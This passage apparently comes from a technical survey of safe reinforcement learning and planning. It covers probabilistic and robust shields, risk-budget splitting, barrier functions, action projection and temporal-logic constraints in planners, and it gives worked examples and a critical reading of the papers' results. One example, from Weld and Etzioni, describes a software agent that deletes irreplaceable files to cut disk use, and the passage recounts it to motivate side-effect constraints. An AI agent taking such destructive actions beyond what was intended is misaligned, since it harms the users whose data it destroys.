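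The share of runs that break the rule can never exceed the limit, because the average level over all possible runs starts at the limit and never rises, and every violating state has a level of 1. This holds throughout training for any policy that obeys the two conditions. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit, including those that depend on history. Value iteration, the usual way of computing $\beta$, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early could make the shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a version that also gives an upper bound.

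They tested the method on six tasks with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, and used PPO to learn both the actions and the levels. One task was a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task and earned nearly the maximum reward on the four grid worlds. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraints, but neither earned a high reward on every task.

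The shielded agent has to choose a level for every possible next state, which makes the learning problem larger. It learned somewhat more slowly than plain PPO on most tasks, and much more slowly on the two bridge-crossing tasks. There, plain PPO quickly learned to head straight for the goal, while the shielded agent had to find a safer path. The method also requires knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

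### Robust shields for uncertain probabilities

Designers often know a transition probability only within a range. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is somewhere between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst and blocks it. A shield that assumes the best allows it, which lets the agent collect the data needed to narrow the range. (This is optimism about the environment, while the optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues is optimistic about the policy.)

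*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines the robust approach with ProbShield's design. As in ProbShield, the agent submits an action, along with a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets must stay within the current budget for every set of transition probabilities in the allowed range. The limit holds if the true probabilities lie in that range.

The ranges come from samples. If an action has never caused a slip in 100 tries, a 95% confidence interval for the slip probability still extends to 3.6%. All the intervals in a model have to be right at once, so for 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, this interval would have to extend to about 10%. With 10,000 tries of the action, it would extend to 0.1%. No number of samples rules out a rare slip, so the designer must also know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability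 for those that do.

The experiments compared robust shields with a ProbShield that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. With few or a moderate number of samples, the ProbShield often exceeded the limit. Agents with robust shields stayed within it but earned less reward, and the gap between them and an agent whose shield used the true probabilities narrowed as the number of samples grew. With too few samples on slippery Pac-Man, no robust shield could meet the limit in the worst case, so training could not start.

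The measured safety rates are weak evidence because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that breaks the rule in 10% of episodes has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. The main evidence for the robust shield's safety is the proof.

### How a shield can admit every safe policy

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the two results define a shield differently. In the theorem, the shield receives only the history and the agent's choice of action. A robust shield also receives the budgets, which contain information about the branches the agent does not enter.

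In the left room of the coin-flip example, policies A and C choose the same action after the same history. To take the risky action there, policy A must have assigned a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right before the flip. Policy C would need a budget of 1 for both, which the shield rejects, so the shield can allow A and B and still block C. If the shield set the budgets itself, the impossibility theorem would apply again. For example, fixed budgets of $p$ for the left room and $1-p$ for the right produce one of the saturated shields described above, which blocks A or B whatever $p$ is.

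When the transition probabilities and the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, every safe policy has suitable budgets, namely its own probabilities of violation from each possible next state. These average to its current probability of violation, so they satisfy the shield's condition.

The paper's formal theorem is slightly weaker than its summary. For every safe policy, there is a possibly different policy that obeys the shield and earns almost as much reward, whichever transition probabilities in the range are the true ones. Some reward may be lost because the shield uses an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, and a very cautious policy may need a budget below that bound. If the bound is exact, no reward is lost.

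An agent that learns with the shield in place must also learn the budgets. An existing policy that outputs only actions does not supply budgets, so someone would have to calculate its probability of violation from each state it might reach. Those probabilities would already be enough to determine whether the policy needs a shield.

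## Enforcing a property when the dynamics are unknown or continuous

All the shields so far start from a model of the environment, even if the model gives some probabilities only as a range. An agent without a model cannot tell which actions are dangerous, and finding out by trial may be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the simplest case, called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Whatever rule the agent uses to choose, there is a version of the problem in which it ends up in Hell with probability at least one half.

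A guarantee therefore has to rest on prior knowledge, on a safe fallback, or on accepting some violations early in learning. Plaut and colleagues use a human mentor as the fallback. The agent asks for help when its state is unlike any it has seen, and the mentor demonstrates what to do. This works only if experience in one state is a good guide to similar states. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero over time. The average shortfall can shrink very slowly, because the total over $T$ steps may grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state space. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

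A bound on the average chance of catastrophe per step is also a weak guarantee, because a 1% average over 10,000 steps still means about 100 expected catastrophes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) instead gives a guarantee that the total chance goes to zero.

An agent can fall back on doing nothing where inaction is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy, which works well in familiar situations, or abstain. It acts, and so learns, only when it can be sure that a mistake would not be catastrophic. Abstaining would not help in the media-streaming task, where the buffer drains while the agent waits.

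The method in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) allows early violations but is meant to prevent repeats. The shield records each catastrophic action and the state in which it was taken, then blocks that action in that state from then on. The environment must be discrete, the list must fit in memory, and the agent must recognise a catastrophic action when it happens. The last condition is hard to meet, because the action that made a car crash unavoidable may have come well before the crash.

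### Two policies and a test

RECREG, the method by Goodall and Belardinelli, can use either prior knowledge or early experience. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a separate backup policy only to avoid violations. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action $a$.
2. The shield estimates the probability of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes $a$ now and follows the backup policy from then on.
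3. If this risk is below the step's limit $\epsilon_t$, the agent executes $a$. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.
4. Both policies learn from the result. If the shield rejected $a$, the task policy also lowers its value estimate for $a$ towards zero.

The second step distinguishes RECREG from Recovery RL, an earlier method that also uses a task policy and a backup policy. Recovery RL estimates the risk of an action by assuming that the combined, shielded agent continues from there. If the task policy often chooses risky actions, that estimate can be high even for actions from which the backup policy could easily recover, so the shield intervenes more often than necessary.

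The fourth step discourages the task policy from repeatedly proposing the same rejected action. It relies on rewards never being negative, which is a condition of the convergence theorem. The media-streaming task does not meet this condition because a fast refill gives a reward of −1. A blocked slow refill with a value of zero can then have a higher value than the fast refill the agent needs.

### Dividing the risk budget

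Suppose the agent may break the rule with probability at most $\epsilon = 0.01$ over 100 steps. Dividing this equally gives each step a limit of $\epsilon_t = 0.01/100 = 0.0001$. If the backup policy is perfectly safe and every task action carries the maximum allowed risk, the total probability of violation is $1 - 0.9999^{100} \approx 0.00995$, just under the overall limit of 0.01.

Equal shares don't work for a run without a fixed end. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a series of shrinking shares instead:

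$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2\,(t+1)^2}, \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the shares add up to exactly $\epsilon$, and any finite number of them add up to less. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first step gets 0.0061, the second 0.0015, the tenth 0.00006 and the hundredth 0.0000006. An agent that runs for a long time will therefore hand over to its backup policy unless its own actions carry practically no risk.

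According to the accompanying theorem, the agent stays within $\epsilon$ if the shares add up to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup policy's own risk from the start is below $\epsilon$. The proof omits the backup policy's risk before the task policy acts. Suppose the first step is a crossing where even the backup policy fails with probability just under 0.01, and the task policy then uses its full share at each of the other 99 steps. The total probability of violation is then about 0.0198. A correct bound is the backup policy's risk from the start plus the sum of the shares, which can be almost $2\epsilon$. Subtracting that starting risk from $\epsilon$ before dividing the remainder into shares restores the intended limit.

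Equal shares can also be far too strict. If the run ends with an unavoidable risk of 0.001, every earlier action carries at least that much future risk, so a limit of 0.0001 blocks them all. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore describe a running budget that starts at $\epsilon$, from which the agent subtracts only the immediate risk of each action.

This is less wasteful, but the successive limits no longer add up to $\epsilon$, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a wet room, where even the backup policy fails with probability 0.018, or to a dry room, where it never fails. The action's risk is 0.009, so a budget of 0.01 allows it. The action carries no immediate risk, so in the dry room the agent still has its whole budget and may take another action with a risk of 0.009. If it does, its overall probability of violation is $0.5 \times 0.018 +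 0.5 \times 0.009 = 0.0135$, which is above the budget. ProbShield avoids this by assigning a separate risk level to each possible next state.

### What each mode assumes

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield estimates risk.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | Main assumption | When the guarantee starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true transition probabilities | The model is correct | From the first episode |
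| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from past transitions | Danger shows within $H$ steps, and the agent has tried every action in every state often enough | After those visits, with high probability |
| Model-free | A learned value for the risk over $H$ steps | Danger shows within $H$ steps, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Only in the limit |

The horizon assumption means that if an action's total risk reaches $\epsilon_t$, its risk over the next $H$ steps does too. This is reasonable for a car that has passed its last chance to brake, because it will hit the wall soon. It is less reasonable for a robot waiting where it has a tiny chance of slipping into water at each step. If that chance is one in a million, the risk takes about 100 steps to reach 0.0001, and if it is one in a billion, about 100,000 steps. The robot doesn't know this probability, so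 it doesn't know how large $H$ must be. In the small environments, the horizons ranged from 2 to 20 steps.

In model-based mode, the number of visits required for each state and action is of the order of

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\,|S|\,\log\frac{|S|\,|A|}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the allowed error in the risk estimate, which must be smaller than $\epsilon_t$, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the estimated model is too inaccurate. Errors in the transition probabilities add up over $H$ steps, so each estimate has to be accurate to within $\epsilon'/H$. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of that accuracy.

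For a nine-by-nine grid with five actions, $H = 2$, $\epsilon' = 0.00005$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the more exact formula in the proof requires about 210 billion visits to each of the 405 cell-action pairs. At 2,600 steps per second, the fastest speed that Goodall and Belardinelli report, visiting a single pair that often would take about two and a half years. The theorem shows that the shield becomes reliable with enough data, but their runs took minutes to hours, which is too short for the guarantee to cover the agents they trained.

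### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two learned modes with other methods on nine combinations of task and rule, with ten training runs each. They conclude that both modes reached the required safety level in almost all cases. However, by the required levels printed in their results tables, each mode fell short in four of the nine. An appendix gives a requirement of 0.975 instead of 0.99 for three combinations. If those lower requirements apply, the model-free mode missed one requirement and the model-based mode three, some by less than the statistical error.

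The clearest failure was in a small Pac-Man maze with 8,124 states, where the agent had to avoid the ghost with probability 0.99. The model-free agent reached only 0.894. The model-based agent reached 0.984 but scored 0.06 out of 1, so it hardly ever collected the food. None of the other methods in the table reached 0.99 either.

The exact mode did better. The next table compares it with ProbShield, which is also given the transition probabilities. Each result shows the average return, then the measured probability of staying safe.

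| Task | Required safety | RECREG, exact mode | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00, 1.000 | 0.93, 0.978 |
| 15-by-15 grid with the medic rule | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man maze | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

RECREG achieved higher return than ProbShield on every task. Each method fell slightly short of one safety requirement, by at most about one standard error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference in return to ProbShield's larger action space.

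Other differences may have contributed. RECREG used tables of values, while ProbShield used neural networks trained with PPO. The listed settings give ProbShield a risk limit of 0.01, although the first two tasks allowed 0.04 and 0.05. If that setting applied to every task, ProbShield faced a stricter limit on those two, which would fit its safety of 0.990 in media streaming. In theory, ProbShield's best policy is at least as good as RECREG's, because RECREG optimises only among policies that respect its per-step limits.

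### Shielding with a learned world model

Tables cannot cover the images in the Atari game Seaquest, so Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict how the game will continue. For each proposed action, the world model simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps, in which the agent takes the action and then follows the backup policy. If more than 1% of these futures contain a violation, the backup policy takes over.

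The agents had to follow one of two rules. The first was to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. The second was to surface within 30 steps of collecting a diver. The table shows the average score over five training runs, followed by the violation rate in units of 0.0001.

| Method | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without constraints | 2,440, 5.3 | 2,440, 17.9 |
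| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 706, 9.8 | 580, 1.9 |
| Approximate model-based shielding | 2,350, 4.2 | 2,480, 2.0 |
| RECREG with DreamerV3 | 3,140, 4.4 | 2,700, 2.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 506, 25.6 | 80, 16.8 |
| CPO | 543, 23.9 | 342, 22.0 |

RECREG had the highest score under both rules, although its lead under the second is well within the variation between runs. Approximate model-based shielding, an earlier method by the same two researchers, had slightly fewer violations. The first rule mostly describes good play, so even the unconstrained agent rarely broke it. The second rule is a better test of enforcement, and RECREG reduced violations of it by about 86%.

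The theoretical guarantee does not cover these agents. An episode can last 27,000 steps, so a fixed limit of 0.01 per step adds up to 270 over the episode. Keeping the whole episode within 0.01 would require a limit of about 0.0000004 per step, which is far too small to check with 512 simulated futures. The check also depends on an accurate world model, and a network trained on few examples of a danger may fail to predict it.

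On three simulated navigation tasks, where the agent steered a vehicle using camera images, RECREG cut violations by a factor of 9 to 23 compared with unconstrained DreamerV3. But the agent's return also fell, from 22.2 to 17.3 on the easiest task and by more than half on the other two. RECREG performed almost the same as approximate model-based shielding.

### Barrier functions and the braking car

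Some systems have continuous states but well-understood physics. A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a shield cannot list them all, but a formula can describe which combinations are safe.

Suppose a car is $x$ metres from a wall, moves towards it at speed $v$ and can brake at up to $b$ metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, so its spare distance is

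$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The car can still avoid the wall as long as $h$ is not negative. The states with $h \ge 0$ therefore play the same role as the winning region of a finite game. A control barrier function is a function like $h$ for which the controller can always satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The spare distance may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so it never becomes negative.

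If the car's acceleration is $a$, then $dh/dt = -v(1 + a/b)$, and the condition becomes

$$a \le b\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\Big).$$

The table shows this limit for a car at 10 metres per second with $b = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$ per second.

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
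| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so at least one action always satisfies the condition. A larger $\alpha$ lets the car drive faster for longer and brake harder at the end.

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the physics. If a wet road reduces the braking limit to 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that starts braking 10 metres from the wall still hits it at about 4.5 metres per second. A designer can allow for this by assuming the weakest braking the car might have, or by adding a bounded disturbance to the model. The car must also correct its action often enough, because at 10 metres per second it covers a metre in a tenth of a second.

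Finding a barrier function is easy for this car but difficult in general, especially with moving obstacles. Krasowski and colleagues note that the work of constructing one can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis, which computes the safe region directly, becomes impractical beyond about four dimensions.

### Replacing an action by the nearest safe one

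Action projection replaces an unsafe action $a$ with the closest safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a'} \|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } a' \text{ being safe}.$$

If the learner chooses an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared when the car is 15 metres from the wall, projection makes the car brake at 2.5 metres per second squared instead. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does here, a barrier function turns the projection into a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

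A filter can also use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead. The filter looks for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the learner's choice and brings the system to a region where a known controller can keep it safe forever. If it finds no such sequence at the next step, it continues with the previous plan.

Projection has a drawback for learning. Whether the learner asks for an acceleration of 3, 0 or −1 at 15 metres, the car brakes at 2.5 and the result is the same. The learner gets no indication that −1 was closer to a safe choice than 3. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways of building projection into training:

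- **As part of the environment.** The learner sees only what happens after it proposes an action. Its value estimates become flat across the unsafe actions that lead to the same correction.
- **As part of the policy.** The learning algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. In the car example, a small change makes no difference, so the calculation gives no direction for improvement.

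Both approaches provably have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when projection was part of the policy. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction helps, because proposing −1 then incurs a smaller penalty than proposing 3. With suitable remedies like this one, building projection into the policy matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of environments.

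### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues also compared projection with masking (another name for pre-shielding) and with replacement, a form of post-shielding whose substitute need not be close to the original action and in this study was a random safe action. They tested the methods on the quadrotor task described earlier and on a simpler one, balancing a pendulum, and used the same safe region for every method in each task.

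All three kept every run safe, while the unshielded agents still broke the rules after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. Projection also tends to place the system at the edge of what is safe, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave very little room for the next action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it mainly to people who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

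This ranking comes from training without penalties for corrections. Omitting the penalties hurt projection more than replacement, which fits the later analysis of aliasing, so the benchmark probably overstates projection's disadvantage.

Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. The version tested rescales the learner's whole action range to fit the safe range, and it requires the two ranges to have the same centre. It therefore cannot handle the braking car when the car's range is −5 to 5 and only −5 to −2.5 is safe, because no interval centred on 0 fits inside that safe range.

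Later work tries to remove such restrictions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tests three methods for masking continuous actions, one of which generalises the method above. The test tasks include a three-dimensional quadrotor and a walking robot. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) maps the learner's outputs into the set of feasible actions instead of projecting them, and reports that this can improve learning.

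### Deadlines in continuous space

Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to measured quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the charger is at most 1 metre", and its operators have time windows. $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means $\varphi$ is true at some time between $a$ and $b$ time units from now, and $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means it is true throughout that window. When every window is finite, even a requirement to visit a charger has a deadline and is therefore a safety property.

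Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use barrier functions to enforce such rules throughout learning. One of their rules requires a robot to visit either of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps:

$$G_{[0,210]}\,F_{[0,90]}\,(\text{charger}_1 \vee \text{charger}_2).$$

Their barrier function measures spare time instead of spare distance. For a single target, it is

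$$h = \tau - \frac{d + u_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $d$ is the distance to the target, $u_{\text{target}}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the top speeds of the target and the robot, and $d_{\max}$ is the strongest disturbance. Suppose the charger is 30 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second, while the robot can move at 2 against a disturbance of up to 0.5. With 60 seconds left, the charger could end up 60 metres away, which the robot would need 40 seconds to cover. It can therefore spend up to 20 more seconds on its task. For several targets, the method first finds an order in which the robot can reach them all in time, then applies the tightest of the resulting limits.

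At each step, the filter adds the smallest correction to the learner's action that satisfies the barrier condition. If the robot's speed limit makes this impossible, the filter relaxes the condition only as much as needed. A theorem bounds the resulting delay in terms of the size of the relaxation, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

The robot satisfied the charging rule 99.56% of the time during training. It satisfied a harder rule 95.2% of the time. That rule required it to reach two randomly moving targets in separate time windows, stay with each for 10 steps, and visit a charger regularly. Most failures were late arrivals. Both rules reduced the robot's reward because meeting the deadlines meant leaving the area where it earned reward.

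Yüksel and colleagues describe the learning as model-free, but the filter relies on considerable prior knowledge. It assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, and it requires known limits on the disturbance and on each target's speed. A car has to turn before it can head for a charger, so its barrier function would also have to account for turning time. They suggest how to do this but leave the full analysis to later work.

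## Enforcing safety properties during planning

A planner uses a model of the world to search for a sequence of actions before the agent acts. If a candidate sequence breaks a rule, the planner discards it, wasting only computing time.

This avoids some of the work of building a shield. A shield has to rule out the step into the centre of the three-by-three square of bombs in advance, whereas a planner can try it in its model, find that every continuation fails, and go back. If actions have predictable results, the monitor alone is enough, as long as the plan doesn't end in a trap such as that centre square. A plan also has a last step, so the planner can enforce "eventually" requirements by rejecting any plan that ends before meeting them.

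The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the real environment. If the model leaves out the chance of slipping on the real floor, a plan that passes right beside the water can be safe in the model even though the agent could slip and fall in.

### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed that planners obey two kinds of condition on their side effects. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a software agent to reduce disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

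A "don't disturb" condition $C$ forbids the agent from making $C$ false. Let $W_0$ be the initial state and $W_j$ the state after the plan's $j$-th action. For every instance $C\theta$, such as the condition applied to one particular file, the plan must satisfy

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta \quad\text{for every } j.$$

For the disk, $C$ is "the file is on backup tape or it still exists". Unlike "always $C$", the condition compares each state with the initial one, so if a file that should be private is already readable, the agent doesn't have to fix it. Such conditions cannot contradict each other, because doing nothing satisfies them all.

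Weld and Etzioni also suggest that "don't disturb ($P$ and not $P$)" would stop the agent from changing $P$ at all. Under their definition, this constraint forbids nothing, because "$P$ and not $P$" is never true at the start. Protecting $P$ from any change takes two constraints, "don't disturb $P$" and "don't disturb not $P$".

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner works out when each of the action's effects would break each condition. If it finds a threat, it has four possible repairs:

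- Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. The agent may delete a temporary file that it created itself, because that file did not exist at the start either.
- Confront it, if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, by first making sure that those circumstances don't arise.
- Evade it, by adding a step that keeps the condition true despite the effect. Copying a file to tape before deleting it does this.
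- Refuse to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

A weaker "restore" condition allows what was true at the start to become false during the plan, as long as it is true again at the end. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them has to compress them again. The planner first finds a plan for the user's goal and then adds clean-up steps. It doesn't reconsider the original plan, so it may leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided.

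"Don't disturb" takes priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over "restore". The agent therefore refuses to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting files that have no backup and that it cannot back up. It will leave a file uncompressed if that is the only way to complete a task.

These guarantees assume that the agent knows the initial state completely, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to relax the first two assumptions.

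### Rewriting the rule after each step

"Don't disturb" conditions can't express rules about order or timing. Formula progression handles any LTL rule by rewriting it after each step of a candidate plan. The new formula is the condition that the rest of the plan must satisfy, and the planner drops the branch if the formula becomes false. *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) used temporal logic to make planning faster, by describing what sensible plans look like and discarding the others, but the same procedure enforces safety rules.

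Write $\mathrm{prog}(\varphi, \sigma)$ for the formula that remains of $\varphi$ after a step with label set $\sigma$. A label becomes "true" if it is in $\sigma$ and "false" otherwise. "Not", "and" and "or" stay in place, and the temporal operators follow these rules:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{prog}(X\varphi, \sigma) &= \varphi \\
\mathrm{prog}(G\varphi, \sigma) &= \mathrm{prog}(\varphi, \sigma) \wedge G\varphi \\
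\mathrm{prog}(\varphi\,W\,\psi, \sigma) &= \mathrm{prog}(\psi, \sigma) \vee \big(\mathrm{prog}(\varphi, \sigma) \wedge (\varphi\,W\,\psi)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Take the bomb rule $\varphi = G\,\neg(b \wedge Xb \wedge XXb)$, where $b$ means that the robot is on a bomb, and a branch in which the robot spends three steps on bombs:

| Step | Labels | Formula for the rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | $\varphi$ |
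| 1 | $\{b\}$ | $\varphi \wedge \neg(b \wedge Xb)$ |
| 2 | $\{b\}$ | $\varphi \wedge \neg b$ |
| 3 | $\{b\}$ | false |

After the first step, the robot may not spend the next two steps on bombs. After the second, the next step may not be on a bomb. The third step is on a bomb, which makes the formula false, so the planner drops the branch. If the third step had been on plain ground, the formula would have returned to $\varphi$.

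The four formulas correspond to the four states of the bomb monitor. Progression therefore builds the monitor as the search runs, adding only the parts that the search reaches. This helps when the full monitor is too large to build, as with the rule that a submarine must be at the surface exactly 30 steps after each step with a diver on board.

Progression can miss a contradiction in a formula that contains "eventually". For example, $F\,\text{dock} \wedge G\,\neg\text{dock}$ cannot be satisfied, but progression leaves it unchanged at every step where the agent is not at the dock, so the planner never drops a branch that avoids the dock. Progression also doesn't indicate which of the remaining branches lead towards the goal.

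### Compiling a rule into the planning problem

Compilation rewrites the planning problem so that an ordinary planner produces only plans that satisfy the safety rule. Most planners read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. PDDL3 added trajectory constraints, which apply to the whole sequence of states, not just the last one.

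Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, compile five of these constraints. One of their two methods works as follows:

| Constraint | Meaning | What the compiler adds |
|---|---|---|
| Always $p$ | $p$ is true in every state | Actions may not make $p$ false |
| At most once $p$ | $p$ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | A variable "seen $p$", and a ban on making $p$ true again |
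| Sometime before ($p$, $q$) | Before $p$ is true, $q$ has been true | A variable "seen $q$", and a ban on making $p$ true without it |
| Sometime $p$ | $p$ is true in at least one state | A variable that records this, which the goal requires |
| Sometime after ($p$, $q$) | Whenever $p$ is true, $q$ is true then or later | A variable that $p$ switches off and $q$ switches on, which the goal requires |

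The first three are safety properties, so the compiler can block the violating action. The last two contain an "eventually", so the planner can check them only at the end of the plan.

"Visit A before B" becomes "sometime before (at B, at A)". Suppose the robot has one action, which moves it from place $x$ to place $y$. The compiler adds a variable *seenA*, which starts as false unless the robot starts at A, and changes the action like this:

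| | Original action | Added by the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot is at $x$, and $x$ is next to $y$ | If $y$ is B, *seenA* is true |
| Effects | The robot is at $y$ and no longer at $x$ | If $y$ is A, *seenA* becomes true |

The planner now treats B as unreachable until the robot has been to A. If the robot starts at B, the compiler reports that the problem has no solution. The variable *seenA* stores the monitor's state, so the compiled problem is the product of the original problem and the monitor, written in the planner's input language.

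### What compilation costs

An action such as "move from $x$ to $y$" stands for one concrete action per pair of places. Older compilers, such as TCORE, list all the concrete actions before they add the constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues avoid this with two new compilers, LiftedTCORE and LCC. They tested all three on 280 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes for each:

| Compiler | Problems solved | Average number of actions after compilation | Average compilation time |
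|---|---|---|---|
| TCORE | 245 | 21,000 | 4.5 to 6 seconds |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 7 | 0.02 to 0.08 seconds |
| LCC | 246 | 8 | 0.003 seconds |

The new compilers produce far smaller problems, which people can read and debug, but they hardly change how many problems the tested planner solves, because it lists all concrete actions anyway. TCORE did best on a separate set of problems with hundreds of constraints.

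When a robot handles objects, its planner generates grasps, positions and paths during the search and cannot list them in advance. In *When Automata Meet Streams*, Zaman and Neary (2026) compile rules for this kind of planner. Each action updates the monitors' states as it runs, and any violation deletes a "valid" token that no action can restore. The goal requires this token, so the planner's estimate of the distance to the goal becomes infinite, and it drops the branch before spending time on geometric calculations.

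In three simulated robot environments, each added constraint took about 30 to 80 milliseconds to compile. Most of the total time went into the planner's listing of concrete actions, which it repeats whenever a candidate plan turns out to be geometrically impossible.

Zaman and Neary also tried blocking violations with preconditions instead of the token. The planner's translator must then make a separate copy of an action for each combination of ways to satisfy the preconditions. Ten constraints with three ways to satisfy each could require $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ copies. This version ran out of time with only a few constraints in two environments and ran out of memory in the third. The simple precondition for "visit A before B" doesn't cause this problem, but the choice of encoding matters when rules are numerous or complicated.

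### Shielding a tree search under uncertainty

Complete plans are of limited use to a robot whose sensors are noisy and whose actions sometimes fail, so it usually plans one step at a time. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Before each step, it simulates thousands of possible futures from states drawn from that belief. The simulations form a tree, and the robot runs more of them for the actions that look best.

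*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds a shield to this search. The shield allows an action only if, from every set of possible states that may result, the robot can still avoid all unsafe states and reach a target with probability 1.

In one example, each move takes the robot one cell, or two cells with probability 0.2. The robot may be in the second or third cell of a row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. The shield blocks a move to the right because the robot might be in the third cell and slide into the obstacle.

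The shield can act only on the robot's next move, at the root of the tree, or on every simulated move as well. Sheng and colleagues compared the two on grid worlds with obstacles, a limited battery or dangerous rocks. The table gives the average return and number of unsafe visits over ten runs, for the largest version of each task:

| Task | No shield | Shield at the root | Shield throughout the tree |
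|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 974, 1.9 | 939, 0 | 964, 0 |
| Battery | −199, 192.1 | −248, 0 | 934, 0 |
| Rocks | 1,008, 1.9 | −119, 0 | 540, 0 |

Both shields prevented every unsafe visit, but the robot earned much less reward with the root-only shield on two of the tasks. Simulations under that shield still include unsafe moves that the robot will not be allowed to make later, so they give misleading estimates of how good each next move is. In the battery task, the unshielded robot probably ran out of energy and stayed stranded. The shield throughout the tree did much better there, partly because it also rules out moves after which the robot might never reach its target. Planning with it was also faster in that task, at 0.62 seconds per step against 1.54 without a shield, but slower in the other two.

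Computing the safe region for a whole grid took more than an hour for three of the nine task versions, so Sheng and colleagues divided each grid into parts and computed a safe region for each part. They used this divided shield to obtain the results above. The largest model had 1.2 million states. The divided shield can block some safe moves because it may miss a route that leaves a room and comes back.

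The guarantee can fail because the robot represents its belief by a finite sample of possible states. If the sample leaves out an unlikely state from which a move would be dangerous, the shield may allow the move. Sheng and colleagues note that the sample must be large enough. A follow-up, *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), deals with other moving agents whose behaviour is unknown. Its method predicts a region where each agent will be, builds the shield around those regions, and allows a preset failure rate. In tests on three tasks, the method met its safety requirements within that rate.

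### Checking robot plans written by language models

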